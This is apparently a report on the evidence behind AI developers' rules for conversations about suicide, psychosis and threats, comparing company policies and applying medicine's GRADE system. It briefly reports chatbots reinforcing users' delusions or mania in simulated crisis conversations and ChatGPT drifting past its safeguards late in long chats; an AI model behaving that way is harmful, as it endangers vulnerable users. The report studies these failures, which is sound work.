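# Evidence standards for adopting clinical, psychological and legal frameworks in AI model behaviour policies

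## How AI developers turn clinical, psychological and legal frameworks into rules for models

A behaviour policy is an AI developer's written account of how its model should respond in a given kind of situation. Developers use these policies to train and test models and to design the products around them. Doctors, psychologists and courts dealt with many of these situations long before chatbots existed, such as when a person talks of suicide, believes that strangers are putting thoughts into his head, or threatens somebody else. Developers therefore take categories, scales, protocols, thresholds and norms ("external frameworks") from those fields and rewrite them as instructions for models.

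OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If that share has held, roughly 1.5 million people a week have such conversations, and a rule for these conversations that does even slightly more harm than good could affect all of them.

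How good should the evidence for a borrowed framework be before AI developers turn it into a rule? Medicine's main formal system for assessing the evidence behind its own advice, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates the evidence and, separately, the strength of the recommendation that a panel bases on it. Whether AI developers do anything similar depends first on how they write their rules.

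### From a written policy to a model's answer

OpenAI's main behaviour policy is the Model Spec, a public document that dates from 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as an interface rather than an implementation, meaning that it sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants but mostly not how to produce it. Every rule has an authority level. Users and the businesses that build on the model can change defaults, but nobody outside OpenAI can switch off a hard rule. If a borrowed framework leads to a mistaken rule, people can therefore work around it only if it is a default.

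Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications comment on it. OpenAI lists four usual reasons for an update: public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in higher-level policy, and new capabilities or products. The list does not include new research on what helps people in distress, though the policy teams could presumably bring it in.

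A written rule affects a model only once developers convey it to the model, mostly through training. Anthropic's December 2025 post *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes training its model, Claude, with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers. Anthropic determines what counts as appropriate from people's feedback on how Claude should act and from data generated from the company's own thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. Anthropic also gives Claude a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation on Claude.ai.

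Developers also use safeguards outside the model. On Claude.ai, a classifier (a small AI model that scans conversations) looks for signs of suicidal thinking and brings up a banner with crisis resources. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company's classifiers block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. A small team of human reviewers at OpenAI reads conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and can ban the account. Usage policies set rules for users rather than for the model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, the company can warn, throttle or suspend people who break the rules.

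Any of these layers can fail even if the written policy is sound. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A framework with excellent clinical evidence could fail in a chatbot for that reason alone, and no clinical study would have detected the problem.

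### Five kinds of borrowed framework

"Framework" is a loose word. It covers at least five different things, and they need different kinds of support.

A diagnostic category sorts symptoms or people into types. OpenAI, for example, based one of its internal guides on psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, as in delusions) and mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). Before adopting such a category, a developer would want to know whether anyone can recognise it from typed messages alone.

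A risk scale ranks severity. The best-known one for suicide is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives clinicians a common language for how serious a person's risk is (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention*). OpenAI and Anthropic do not name a scale in their public accounts, but both distinguish levels of risk. OpenAI counts suicidal ideation separately from planning or intent, and Anthropic assesses the "specificity and imminency" of risk when somebody reports a concern about a user. A scale needs evidence that its grades predict outcomes, or at least lead to better care.

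Response protocols set out what a helper should do. For example, ChatGPT uses a grounding exercise in which a frightened person names five things they can see, four they can touch and three they can hear. The question for these protocols, as for medical treatments, is whether people who receive them end up better off than people who receive something else.

Developers also set thresholds for action. OpenAI may contact the police when its reviewers find an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Researchers could measure how many false alarms a given threshold produces and how many real threats it misses, but deciding how many false alarms to accept to prevent one assault is a value judgement.

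Studies can do even less to settle legal or ethical norms. Clinicians owe their patients confidentiality, with an exception for imminent danger. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether an AI company should have the same exception as clinicians. Studies can describe what happens to people when a company does or does not act, but not whether the company owes them the same duty as a clinician.

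Real features tend to combine several of these. A crisis banner, for example, involves a category (suicidal ideation), a threshold at which the classifier triggers, and a protocol (refer the person to a helpline). Good evidence that helplines are effective would not show that the banner appears at the right moment.

### Two routes from the clinic to the rule

OpenAI has given the fuller account of how a borrowed idea becomes trained behaviour. The process that OpenAI published in October 2025 has five steps:

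1. Staff map the types of potential harm.
2. They measure those harms with tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Staff train the model and change the product.
5. They measure again, and revise.

This process produces "taxonomies", detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and what the model should and should not do in them. One covers severe mental health symptoms and another covers emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI applies the same method to suicide and self-harm.

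Turning clinical frameworks into rules for models involves many choices, as OpenAI's mental health taxonomy shows. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its suicide work already covered the most acute form of depression. The clinicians it consulted agreed with that focus. In one of the company's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT acknowledges that he is scared, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a grounding exercise and slow breathing, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line. Each of these steps is a decision about care. Contradicting a delusion outright in the first reply may be right, but OpenAI cites no study to support it, and the announcement includes the example without the taxonomy behind it.

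More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a network of nearly 300. Each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety, and giving general guidance. All four rely on expert judgement, meaning a specialist's conclusion about what to do rather than the observations behind it. None is a search of the research literature, and none involves finding out what happened to users afterwards. The last step of the process largely measures how often the model complies with the taxonomy, though clinicians did not always agree on what a good answer was. This step can therefore show that the model is breaking a rule, but it is poorly suited to showing that the rule is wrong.

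Anthropic relies more on outside organisations. Its undated protocol on suicide and self-harm commits Claude to responding with empathy, referring people to trained personnel and encouraging them to turn to someone they trust. ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of services in more than 170 countries, provides the helplines in Anthropic's banner and has advised the company on empathetic crisis response. Anthropic has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's October account does not mention that last group.

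Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is more general than the protocol. It is the company's final authority on how Claude should behave, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. It is written mainly for Claude, whereas the Model Spec is written mainly for people. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 version replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It still includes some flat rules. Dataconomy's *Anthropic overhauls Claude's constitution with new safety ethics principles* (2026) quotes one that says Claude must always refer users to emergency services, or give basic safety information, when a life is at risk.

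Explaining the reasons for a rule, rather than only stating it, should work well for frameworks borrowed from other fields, because developers can then say how uncertain the evidence is. For example, they can note that a technique helps adults by telephone but that nobody has tried it by chat. However, an explanation can be persuasive and still wrong, and a developer can write a convincing one without any supporting studies.

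### Where developers differ

In their primer, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI developers as of February 2026. They wrote it for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, ahead of a workshop that OpenAI hosted in March 2026.

| Developer | Approach to suicide and self-harm | Younger users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Classifier and crisis banner; training against telling users what they want to hear | Adults only |
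| DeepSeek | No mention in its terms of use | Refers to each country's age laws |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Safety filter; sends high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | Parental controls at 13 and under |
| Meta (Llama) | Safety classifier that outside developers may use or not | Separate approach for teenagers |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathic validation, grounding exercises, crisis lines | Separate protections for teenagers |
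| xAI (Grok) | Ban on promoting self-harm; crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | 13 and over; a children's mode |

Nearly everyone agrees on offering crisis resources, but developers differ on what to do next. Google's policy was to stop and redirect the user, while OpenAI's was to keep talking and offer something close to a therapeutic technique. The research might be too thin to choose between them, or legal caution might explain the difference. Saltz and Leibowicz report that developers work largely in isolation and that legal and competitive worries limit what they share, so outsiders have little information for judging which explanation is right.

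Since February, OpenAI has introduced a separate ChatGPT for Teens. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules on under-18s, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. Anthropic still requires users to be at least 18.

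Information about how models behave has also improved. In August 2026, the evaluator Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants from eight developers. When accessed through APIs, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Automated judges scored the conversations and the users were simulated, so the results don't measure outcomes for real people.

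### What "evidence-based" refers to

Medical evidence includes randomised trials and observational studies. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to one treatment or another and compare the results. A developer could randomly show half of its at-risk users a helpline banner alone and the other half a banner and a continued conversation, then count how many in each group reached help. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything but the treatment. In an observational study, researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. People who click on a helpline banner may already be readier to accept help than people who ignore it, and researchers can easily mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the banner.

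A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet criteria set in advance, assesses their quality and summarises their results. This makes it harder to select only the convenient studies. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel writes for practitioners. Good guidelines rest on systematic reviews, but a panel can also write one from opinion.

Anthropic uses "evidence-based" five times in its short protocol, once in a heading. It applies the phrase to its overall approach, to unnamed frameworks and to its methods of judging suicide risk. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, may have influenced the wording. The most specific passage links crisis stabilisation to less isolation, help with regulating emotion and a sense of being heard. Anthropic cites no study there and does not explain whether the evidence comes from clinics, telephone lines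 or chatbots. This gap is serious because findings about trained counsellors may not apply to a language model. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, a follow-up from June 2026, lists the use of clinical guidance developed for conversations between humans among the open challenges.

In its October 2025 account, OpenAI appeals to experts and to "sound clinical judgment" rather than using the phrase. This is a smaller and arguably more accurate claim.

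Neither company publishes the studies behind each of its rules on these subjects, or a rating of how strong those studies are. Saltz and Leibowicz report no such publications by the other four developers, but they were not looking for them. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, an open test from September 2026 that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop, extends expert judgement to everyday conversations about mental health, but it does not supply these studies or ratings.

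The closest thing to a rating comes from outside the companies. Transluce scored models on 14 behaviours, which it defined with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. It describes half of the behaviours as clinically validated, with a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half as exploratory. These two grades apply to items in a test, not to any developer's rules. Recent models still help with creative writing when the details suggest that it may be about the user's own suicide, a behaviour that Transluce calls a gray area.

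## How GRADE rates evidence and grades recommendations

Before GRADE, guideline panels used many grading systems, which often gave a single grade for both how good the evidence was and how firmly a doctor should act on it. The GRADE Working Group, made up of methodologists and guideline writers, began work on a common replacement in 2000. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls separating the two judgements the system's defining feature.

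GRADE's guidance then spread over dozens of articles. In 2025 the BMJ published a seven-part restatement of the essentials, called Core GRADE. Its scope is deliberately narrow. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes it as a method for comparing care options and making recommendations about individual patients. Rules for chatbots are outside that scope, so anyone applying GRADE to them has to adapt it.

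### From a question to a level of certainty

A panel first writes its question in four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. "Does this drug work?" is too vague, because a drug can work better than a placebo but worse than an older drug. The panel then lists the outcomes that matter to patients and marks some as critical to the decision.

Reviewers search for all relevant studies, and the panel rates the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. One trial can provide good evidence about deaths but poor evidence about quality of life, for instance if many patients stopped answering questionnaires.

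The starting level depends on the study design. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies start at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, justify the gap by pointing out that statistical adjustment can leave some of the differences between treated and untreated people in place. The panel then considers five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level each and sometimes by two:

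- **Risk of bias:** the investigators ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for example by letting assessors know who had received the treatment.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree, and no explanation that the reviewers proposed in advance accounts for it.
- **Indirectness:** the studies answer a somewhat different question.
- **Imprecision:** the studies are too small to rule out results that would change the conclusion.
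- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results probably never appeared.

Rating evidence for imprecision involves a value judgement about how large a benefit must be to be worthwhile. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. Across the trials, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible true values) from 6 to 52. If a panel decides that preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 would be worthwhile, the whole interval is above the threshold and the rating stays where it is. If the panel sets the threshold at 10, part of the same interval falls below it and the panel lowers the rating by one level.

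Guyatt, Wang and colleagues illustrate publication bias with 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A panel would have similar reason to suspect publication bias if an AI developer tested rules on its own users and alone decided which results to release.

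The *GRADE Handbook* also allows ratings to go up, mainly for observational studies, for three reasons. The first is a large effect: a treatment that more than doubles or halves a risk can raise the rating one level, and a fivefold change can raise it two. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which larger doses produce larger effects. The third is likely confounding that would have weakened the effect, as when sicker patients received the treatment and still did better. Core GRADE keeps only the first two reasons, and even these can mislead. Several studies once linked heavier coffee drinking to more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, since heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

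GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low, and each level has its own wording. The panel writes that a treatment "improves" an outcome when certainty is high, "likely improves" it when certainty is moderate, and "may improve" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the panel writes that the effect is very uncertain.

### An example with numbers

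*GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) works through a decision about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Many patients take warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause bleeding and requires frequent blood tests. The decision is whether patients at moderate to high risk of stroke should switch to dabigatran, a newer drug with a fixed dose. One large trial compared the two drugs in 12,098 patients over about two years.

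| Critical outcome | Warfarin, per 1,000 patients | Change with dabigatran, per 1,000 (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 81 | 8 fewer (17 fewer to 1 more) | Moderate |
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere | 34 | 11 fewer (15 fewer to 6 fewer) | Moderate |
| Major bleeding | 70 | 4 fewer (12 fewer to 6 more) | Moderate |
| Heart attack | 12 | 4 more (0 to 9 more) | Low |

All four rows started with a high rating because the evidence came from a randomised trial. Every row then lost a level because patients and doctors knew who was taking warfarin, which might have made dabigatran look better. The heart attack row lost another level for imprecision because there were fewer than 300 heart attacks and the confidence interval was wide. The panel also treated the burden of treatment as critical and was highly certain, on expert opinion alone, that dabigatran is less of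 a burden.

The overall certainty is supposed to be the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Here that would be low, because the evidence on heart attacks is rated low, yet Alonso-Coello and colleagues call it moderate. Perhaps they thought four extra heart attacks per 1,000 were unlikely to change the decision. Whatever the reason, people who helped to design GRADE did not apply the rule mechanically in their own teaching example.

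### Indirectness

The dabigatran trial enrolled the right kind of patient and measured outcomes that patients care about. Developers who borrow from medicine will rarely have evidence that fits so well, so indirectness is likely to be the most important of the five reasons for rating down the evidence behind their rules.

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the PICO that a panel must decide about and the PICO of the best available studies. Before lowering the rating for a mismatch, the panel has to judge whether it would change the size of the effect. Often it wouldn't. For example, treatments usually have similar relative effects in older and younger patients. Reviewers can check this when studies include both groups, but if studies include only one, the panel has to reason from mechanisms or similar cases, which is less reliable.

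**Population.** The people studied may differ from the patients a recommendation covers in age, as when a guideline on pancreatitis in children relied on antibiotic studies in adults, or they may have a different condition. The condition itself may also change. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Although nobody had found a flaw in the trials, the WHO panel concluded that they had become very indirect evidence and made a strong recommendation against the antibodies.

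Indirect evidence can also provide more certainty than direct evidence. One review team asked whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than tissue valves in people on dialysis. Observational studies of those patients provided only very low certainty. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, so the team turned to five randomised trials of warfarin in other populations. Warfarin roughly tripled the rate of bleeding (ratio 2.99, confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The team lowered the rating for indirectness and still had moderate certainty. Evidence about harms tends to apply well to other populations, because a drug's side effects are often similar whatever illness it treats.

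**Intervention.** Studies may use a different dose or duration, or more skilled providers. Published descriptions may also be too vague to copy. Surveys found that cardiac rehabilitation programmes differed substantially from those that had worked in trials, partly because the trial reports left out so much detail. Studies may also test outdated technology. For example, glucose monitors for people with diabetes have improved so quickly that guideline panels must either exclude studies of old devices or include them at lower certainty.

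Some people also don't take up the treatment they are offered. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, an invitation to a colonoscopy reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years, but many of those invited never had one. In an analysis of the Norwegian participants, the reduction for those who had the procedure was 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. Someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs the 45% figure, while a health ministry deciding whether to send out invitations needs the 18% figure.

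Investigators can make a treatment look good by comparing it with a poor alternative. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotics with haloperidol at 20 mg a day, far above the recommended dose, which exaggerated the new drugs' advantage in side effects. Seven of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients into a control treatment after an earlier trial had shown that another treatment was better. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

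**Outcome.** Follow-up may be too short, or investigators may measure a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for what patients care about. For example, kidney failure can disturb the balance of calcium and phosphate, which may lead to broken bones, but early trials of new treatments measured only calcium and phosphate. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues would lower the rating of that evidence by two levels when it is used to judge the effect on fractures. They would lower the rating of evidence on bone density by perhaps one level, since bone density is probably a better predictor. How far the rating drops depends on how likely the real outcome is to change when the surrogate does.

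Panels sometimes say there is no evidence when they mean there is no direct evidence. One study of recommendations labelled as expert opinion found that most rested on indirect evidence that the panels had not identified as such. The same could be true of AI developers who appeal to clinical judgement. If so, they would do better to name the indirect evidence and rate it. Doing so also limits overconfidence. In 2020, indirect evidence led many people to place misguided hopes in hydroxychloroquine for covid-19.

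### Writing a PICO for a model rule

ChatGPT's grounding exercise for frightened users shows how the four parts change.

| | A typical clinical study | A rule for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients whom a clinician has assessed | Users whose messages suggest distress |
| Intervention | A therapist leads the exercise | The model sends a message suggesting it |
| Comparison | Usual care or a waiting list | What the model does at present |
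| Outcome | Symptoms after treatment | Users' welfare days or weeks later |

Users differ from patients mainly because nobody has examined them. The model has only their messages, and the people who write "I'm terrified" include some with panic attacks, others with psychosis and others who are writing fiction. If the exercise helps with panic but not with psychosis, its average effect across users could be much smaller than in a clinic that treats panic.

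The effect of replacing a clinician's care with a model's message depends on why the exercise works. Written instructions might do almost as well as a therapist if the exercise works by turning a person's attention to their surroundings, but they might do far worse if it works because somebody calm is in the room. A trial that tests the exercise and the clinician's care together cannot distinguish these explanations.

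Adherence requires the model to send the message, even late in a long conversation, and the user to do the exercise. Like the health ministry in the colonoscopy example, a developer needs to know how adopting the rule affects all users, including those who never see the message or ignore it. A trial in which every participant completed the exercise under supervision would be indirect evidence of that effect.

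The right comparator is the model's present behaviour. Most chatbots already respond to distress with some kind of support, so an exercise that clearly outperforms a waiting-list control may add little. Present behaviour also changes quickly. In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania far less often than GPT-4o did. A study that used GPT-4o as its control would therefore make almost any new rule look more effective than it is, much as the excessive doses of haloperidol made newer antipsychotics look better.

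The outcome should be users' later welfare, such as whether they are less distressed or have found help. Developers more often measure whether the model complied with the policy or whether clinicians liked its answer. Both are surrogate outcomes, and a developer would need some evidence that they predict welfare before relying on them.

The following example is this report's own, and the trials it assumes may not exist. Suppose several good trials had shown, with high certainty, that therapist-led grounding exercises reduce distress in clinic patients. A panel deciding whether a model should offer these exercises might lower the rating by two levels for indirectness, because the population, intervention and comparison all differ from those in the trials in ways that could change the effect. The certainty would then be low, and the panel could write only that the exercises "may" help users.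 If the developer instead ran a randomised trial with users of its own chatbot and asked about their distress a week later, the evidence would start at high certainty and might not be lowered for indirectness, at least until the model changed substantially.

The same structure applies to diagnostic categories, risk scales and thresholds for action. Schünemann and colleagues treat a test as an intervention because using one always has consequences. On this view, a risk scale is judged by whether users fare better when a model sorts them by it than when it does not. Even a scale that predicts risk accurately could leave users no better off if the model responds badly to the people it places in the highest category.

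### From evidence to a recommendation

A certainty rating does not determine the recommendation, so panels use a checklist called an evidence-to-decision framework, which has twelve criteria for decisions about a whole population. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) treats the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values as the primary considerations. Cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility are secondary, and matter most when a panel decides for a population, as developers nearly always do.

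In the dabigatran example, the **benefits** were fewer strokes and less burden, and the possible **harms** included heart attacks and rare severe side effects. The panel took patients' **values** from a systematic review, which found that patients typically care roughly three times as much about avoiding a stroke as about avoiding a major gut bleed. Patients varied, though, and some would mind the blood tests more than others. The **cost** was high, at an estimated €30 million a year more than warfarin for 66,000 patients. On **equity**, the panel thought dabigatran might help people who live far from a testing clinic, but had no direct research on this.

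Each criterion has a counterpart in a model rule. Values differ among distressed users, some of whom want practical steps while others want to talk. Costs include human reviewers' time. Equity is a concern if developers test a rule only in English, because it could serve speakers of other languages badly. Acceptability covers objections to who bears the harms, as well as ethical principles such as autonomy. Many users would object to a company monitoring their conversations, for example. Feasibility includes whether developers can train a model to follow the rule.

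*Evidence to decision and making recommendations*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), lets panels add their own criteria. A panel on psychiatric drugs might list legal constraints separately so that it considers rules on consent. Developers could do the same with privacy law or a duty to warn. NHMRC also requires panels that adopt another body's recommendation to go through the criteria again, even when the original evidence review is current and relevant. AI developers who adopt medical recommendations have at least as much reason as these panels to repeat this work.

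The dabigatran panel conditionally recommended switching to dabigatran only for patients whose warfarin was poorly controlled even though they took it properly, and staying on warfarin for patients who were well controlled. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's guideline on chronic lung allograft dysfunction defines a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all informed people would follow, and a conditional recommendation as one that most would follow but a substantial number would not. When a recommendation is conditional, doctors should therefore take time to find out what each patient wants. For a behaviour policy, a strong recommendation could justify a hard rule, whereas a conditional one fits better with a default that users can change.

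A recommendation can be conditional even when the evidence is strong. Trials show with high certainty that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months in one type of advanced lung cancer. Some patients will accept the side effects for those months and others will refuse, so Schünemann and colleagues regard a conditional recommendation as reasonable.

*Good or best practice statements* (2022) describes the ungraded statements that GRADE recommends when a panel is very sure that an action does more good than harm, even though the evidence is indirect. A rule that a model should not mock people in distress would qualify, because its benefit is clear without a trial. However, a developer could easily abuse this category by applying it to any rule that merely sounds kind.

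### When weak evidence can justify a strong recommendation

When the certainty of evidence is low or very low, panels should normally make only conditional recommendations, and a strong recommendation is called "discordant". GRADE allows five exceptions. The help page for MAGICapp, a guideline-writing program, lists them with examples in *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*. *GRADE guidelines: 15* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) gives an alternative set, and the table draws on both.

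| Situation | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Life is at risk, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment may help without prohibitive harm | Strongly for | The antiviral oseltamivir for avian flu, based on studies of seasonal flu |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm or cost is well established | Strongly against | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer |
| Two options seem about equally good, on weak evidence, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Strongly for the safer or cheaper one | Treating the bacterium *H. pylori*, rather than using radiotherapy, in an early stomach lymphoma |
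| Two options are equally good, on strong evidence, and one may be more harmful | Strongly against the riskier one | Avoiding ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in pregnancy |
| A treatment may cause catastrophic harm | Strongly against | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

According to MAGICapp, these are situations in which the panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Giving oseltamivir to someone who might die of avian flu is a small mistake if the drug turns out to be useless.

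GRADE's exception for life-threatening situations requires some evidence that a rule helps, and harms that are not prohibitive. AI developers will be tempted to cite it for any rule about suicide or violence, but real danger alone does not meet those requirements. The exceptions that favour caution are harder to apply to chatbots than to drugs, because a doctor can avoid a risky drug by not prescribing it, while a model has to respond somehow, and even ending the conversation is an intervention that may cause harm.

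### How often panels depart from the advice

WHO adopted GRADE in 2007. Alexander, Brito and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, examined 33 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 and found 160 discordant recommendations. Only 25 fitted one of the five situations in which GRADE accepts a strong recommendation despite low-quality evidence. Another 33 had better evidence than the panels had recognised, 29 were in fact good practice statements, and the remaining 73 should have been conditional.

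*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015) reports interviews with panel members about why they made such recommendations. Some saw little value in conditional recommendations or feared that people would ignore them. Some cited politics. Others felt sure of the benefits even though they had rated the evidence as low certainty.

The fear of being ignored has some basis. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found WHO's strong recommendations are adopted more often than its conditional ones. Developers may have another incentive to prefer flat rules, because it is easier to test whether a model always does something than whether it does so in the right cases.

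Chong and colleagues studied eight Irish national guidelines with 202 graded recommendations. The panels graded 151 of these as strong, and 96 of those (64%) were discordant. Sixty rested on very low certainty evidence, 18 on low certainty evidence and 18 on no studies. Of the 78 discordant recommendations that had studies behind them, roughly seven in ten matched one of the five situations, usually the life-threatening one. The panels did not mention this in any of the guidelines, so Chong and colleagues had to infer the matches.

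That share is far higher than the 16% among WHO's discordant recommendations. Half of the Irish guidelines dealt with emergencies, which probably explains part of the gap. The researchers' own judgement may explain another part, because it is easy to find a justification after the fact. The share of strong recommendations that are discordant also varies between organisations. Chong and colleagues cite 12% for UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, 32% for critical care guidelines and 47% for guidelines from the Infectious Diseases Society of America.

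How a panel works seems to affect how often it makes inappropriate discordant recommendations. In *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?*, Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic summarise their study of large American heart and cancer organisations, which label some of their guidelines "evidence based" and others "consensus based". The odds of an inappropriate discordant recommendation were 2.6 times higher in consensus-based heart guidelines than in evidence-based ones, and 5.1 times higher in consensus-based cancer guidelines. Yao and colleagues suspect the consensus label lets panels be less rigorous, and they want organisations to abandon it.

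Discordant recommendations, which are strong despite resting on low-quality evidence, can harm patients. For example, women with breast cancer underwent highly toxic stem cell transplants based on low-quality evidence, and the transplants did not help them. Strong recommendations can also discourage the trials that would reveal the mistake. OpenAI's process for sensitive conversations resembles a consensus-based guideline more than an evidence-based one, so the same warning probably applies.

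### Objections to GRADE

One common complaint is that raters disagree, and Guyatt, Wang and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for it. In three reviews they describe, one team considered a study at high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw, another required two and the third required three. They admit that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often such flaws distort results. They also report that reviewers often disagree when using RoB 2, a leading tool for assessing bias in trials.

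Schünemann and colleagues reply that raters reach reliable judgements after training, and that GRADE was never meant to eliminate judgement. It makes people write down their reasons so that others can see where they disagree. This is a good reply when outsiders can read the reasons, but a weaker one for an AI company that rates its own rules in private, because the company could choose whatever rating was convenient. A reader's letter to the BMJ, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, makes a similar complaint about medicine. The reader believes that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies.

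GRADE starts observational studies two levels below randomised trials, and critics also argue that it undervalues all evidence except trials. But panels can raise the rating of observational studies, and they do not demand trials where the effect is obvious. For example, nobody has run a trial of adrenaline for severe allergic reactions, because patients did so badly without it. A study of more than 97,000 people who had colonoscopies found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. These events are so rare in people who have not had the procedure that the study provides high-certainty evidence of harm without a control group. Similarly, a developer could learn how often it wrongly suspends accounts by reviewing the accounts it has suspended.

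The preference for trials is also less of a burden for AI developers than for surgeons, because a developer can randomise its own users and a large service would soon have enough participants. The developer would still have to obtain consent where appropriate and follow people up, which is harder.

The objection about complex interventions is more serious. Core GRADE compares one intervention with one alternative, whereas a behaviour policy combines many instructions, and the model words its answer differently in every conversation. Guideline developers have complained that GRADE is complicated and takes extra resources. Alonso-Coello and colleagues reply that the complexity lies in the judgements rather than in GRADE. That may justify the paperwork, but it doesn't help a panel decide what to count as the intervention.

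Researchers could treat the written rule, the model version and the product around it as one package, and compare users who get it with users who do not. Such a trial would show whether the package helps, but not which part of it does. Other developers could use the result only if they knew what was in the package. In Core GRADE, an inadequate description of an intervention is a reason to lower the rating for indirectness. Without OpenAI's full taxonomies, an outside panel would probably have to lower its rating for that reason even if a trial had gone well.

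## Sending users in crisis to helplines

Nearly every major developer has adopted a rule of pointing users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refers Americans to 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, and people in Britain to Samaritans. Claude.ai's crisis banner lists local helplines and, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, does not reappear for about two hours.

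The rule of sending users in crisis to helplines needs evidence, even though it seems obvious. It can help users only if helplines help the people who contact them, online prompts get people to make contact, and prompts still do so when they come from a chatbot.

### Whether helplines help callers

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018. It rates 80% of them at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, and rates the overall strength of the evidence as low. Most studies had no control group, and compared callers' moods at the beginning and end of a call or surveyed callers once. Many excluded the people at the highest risk.

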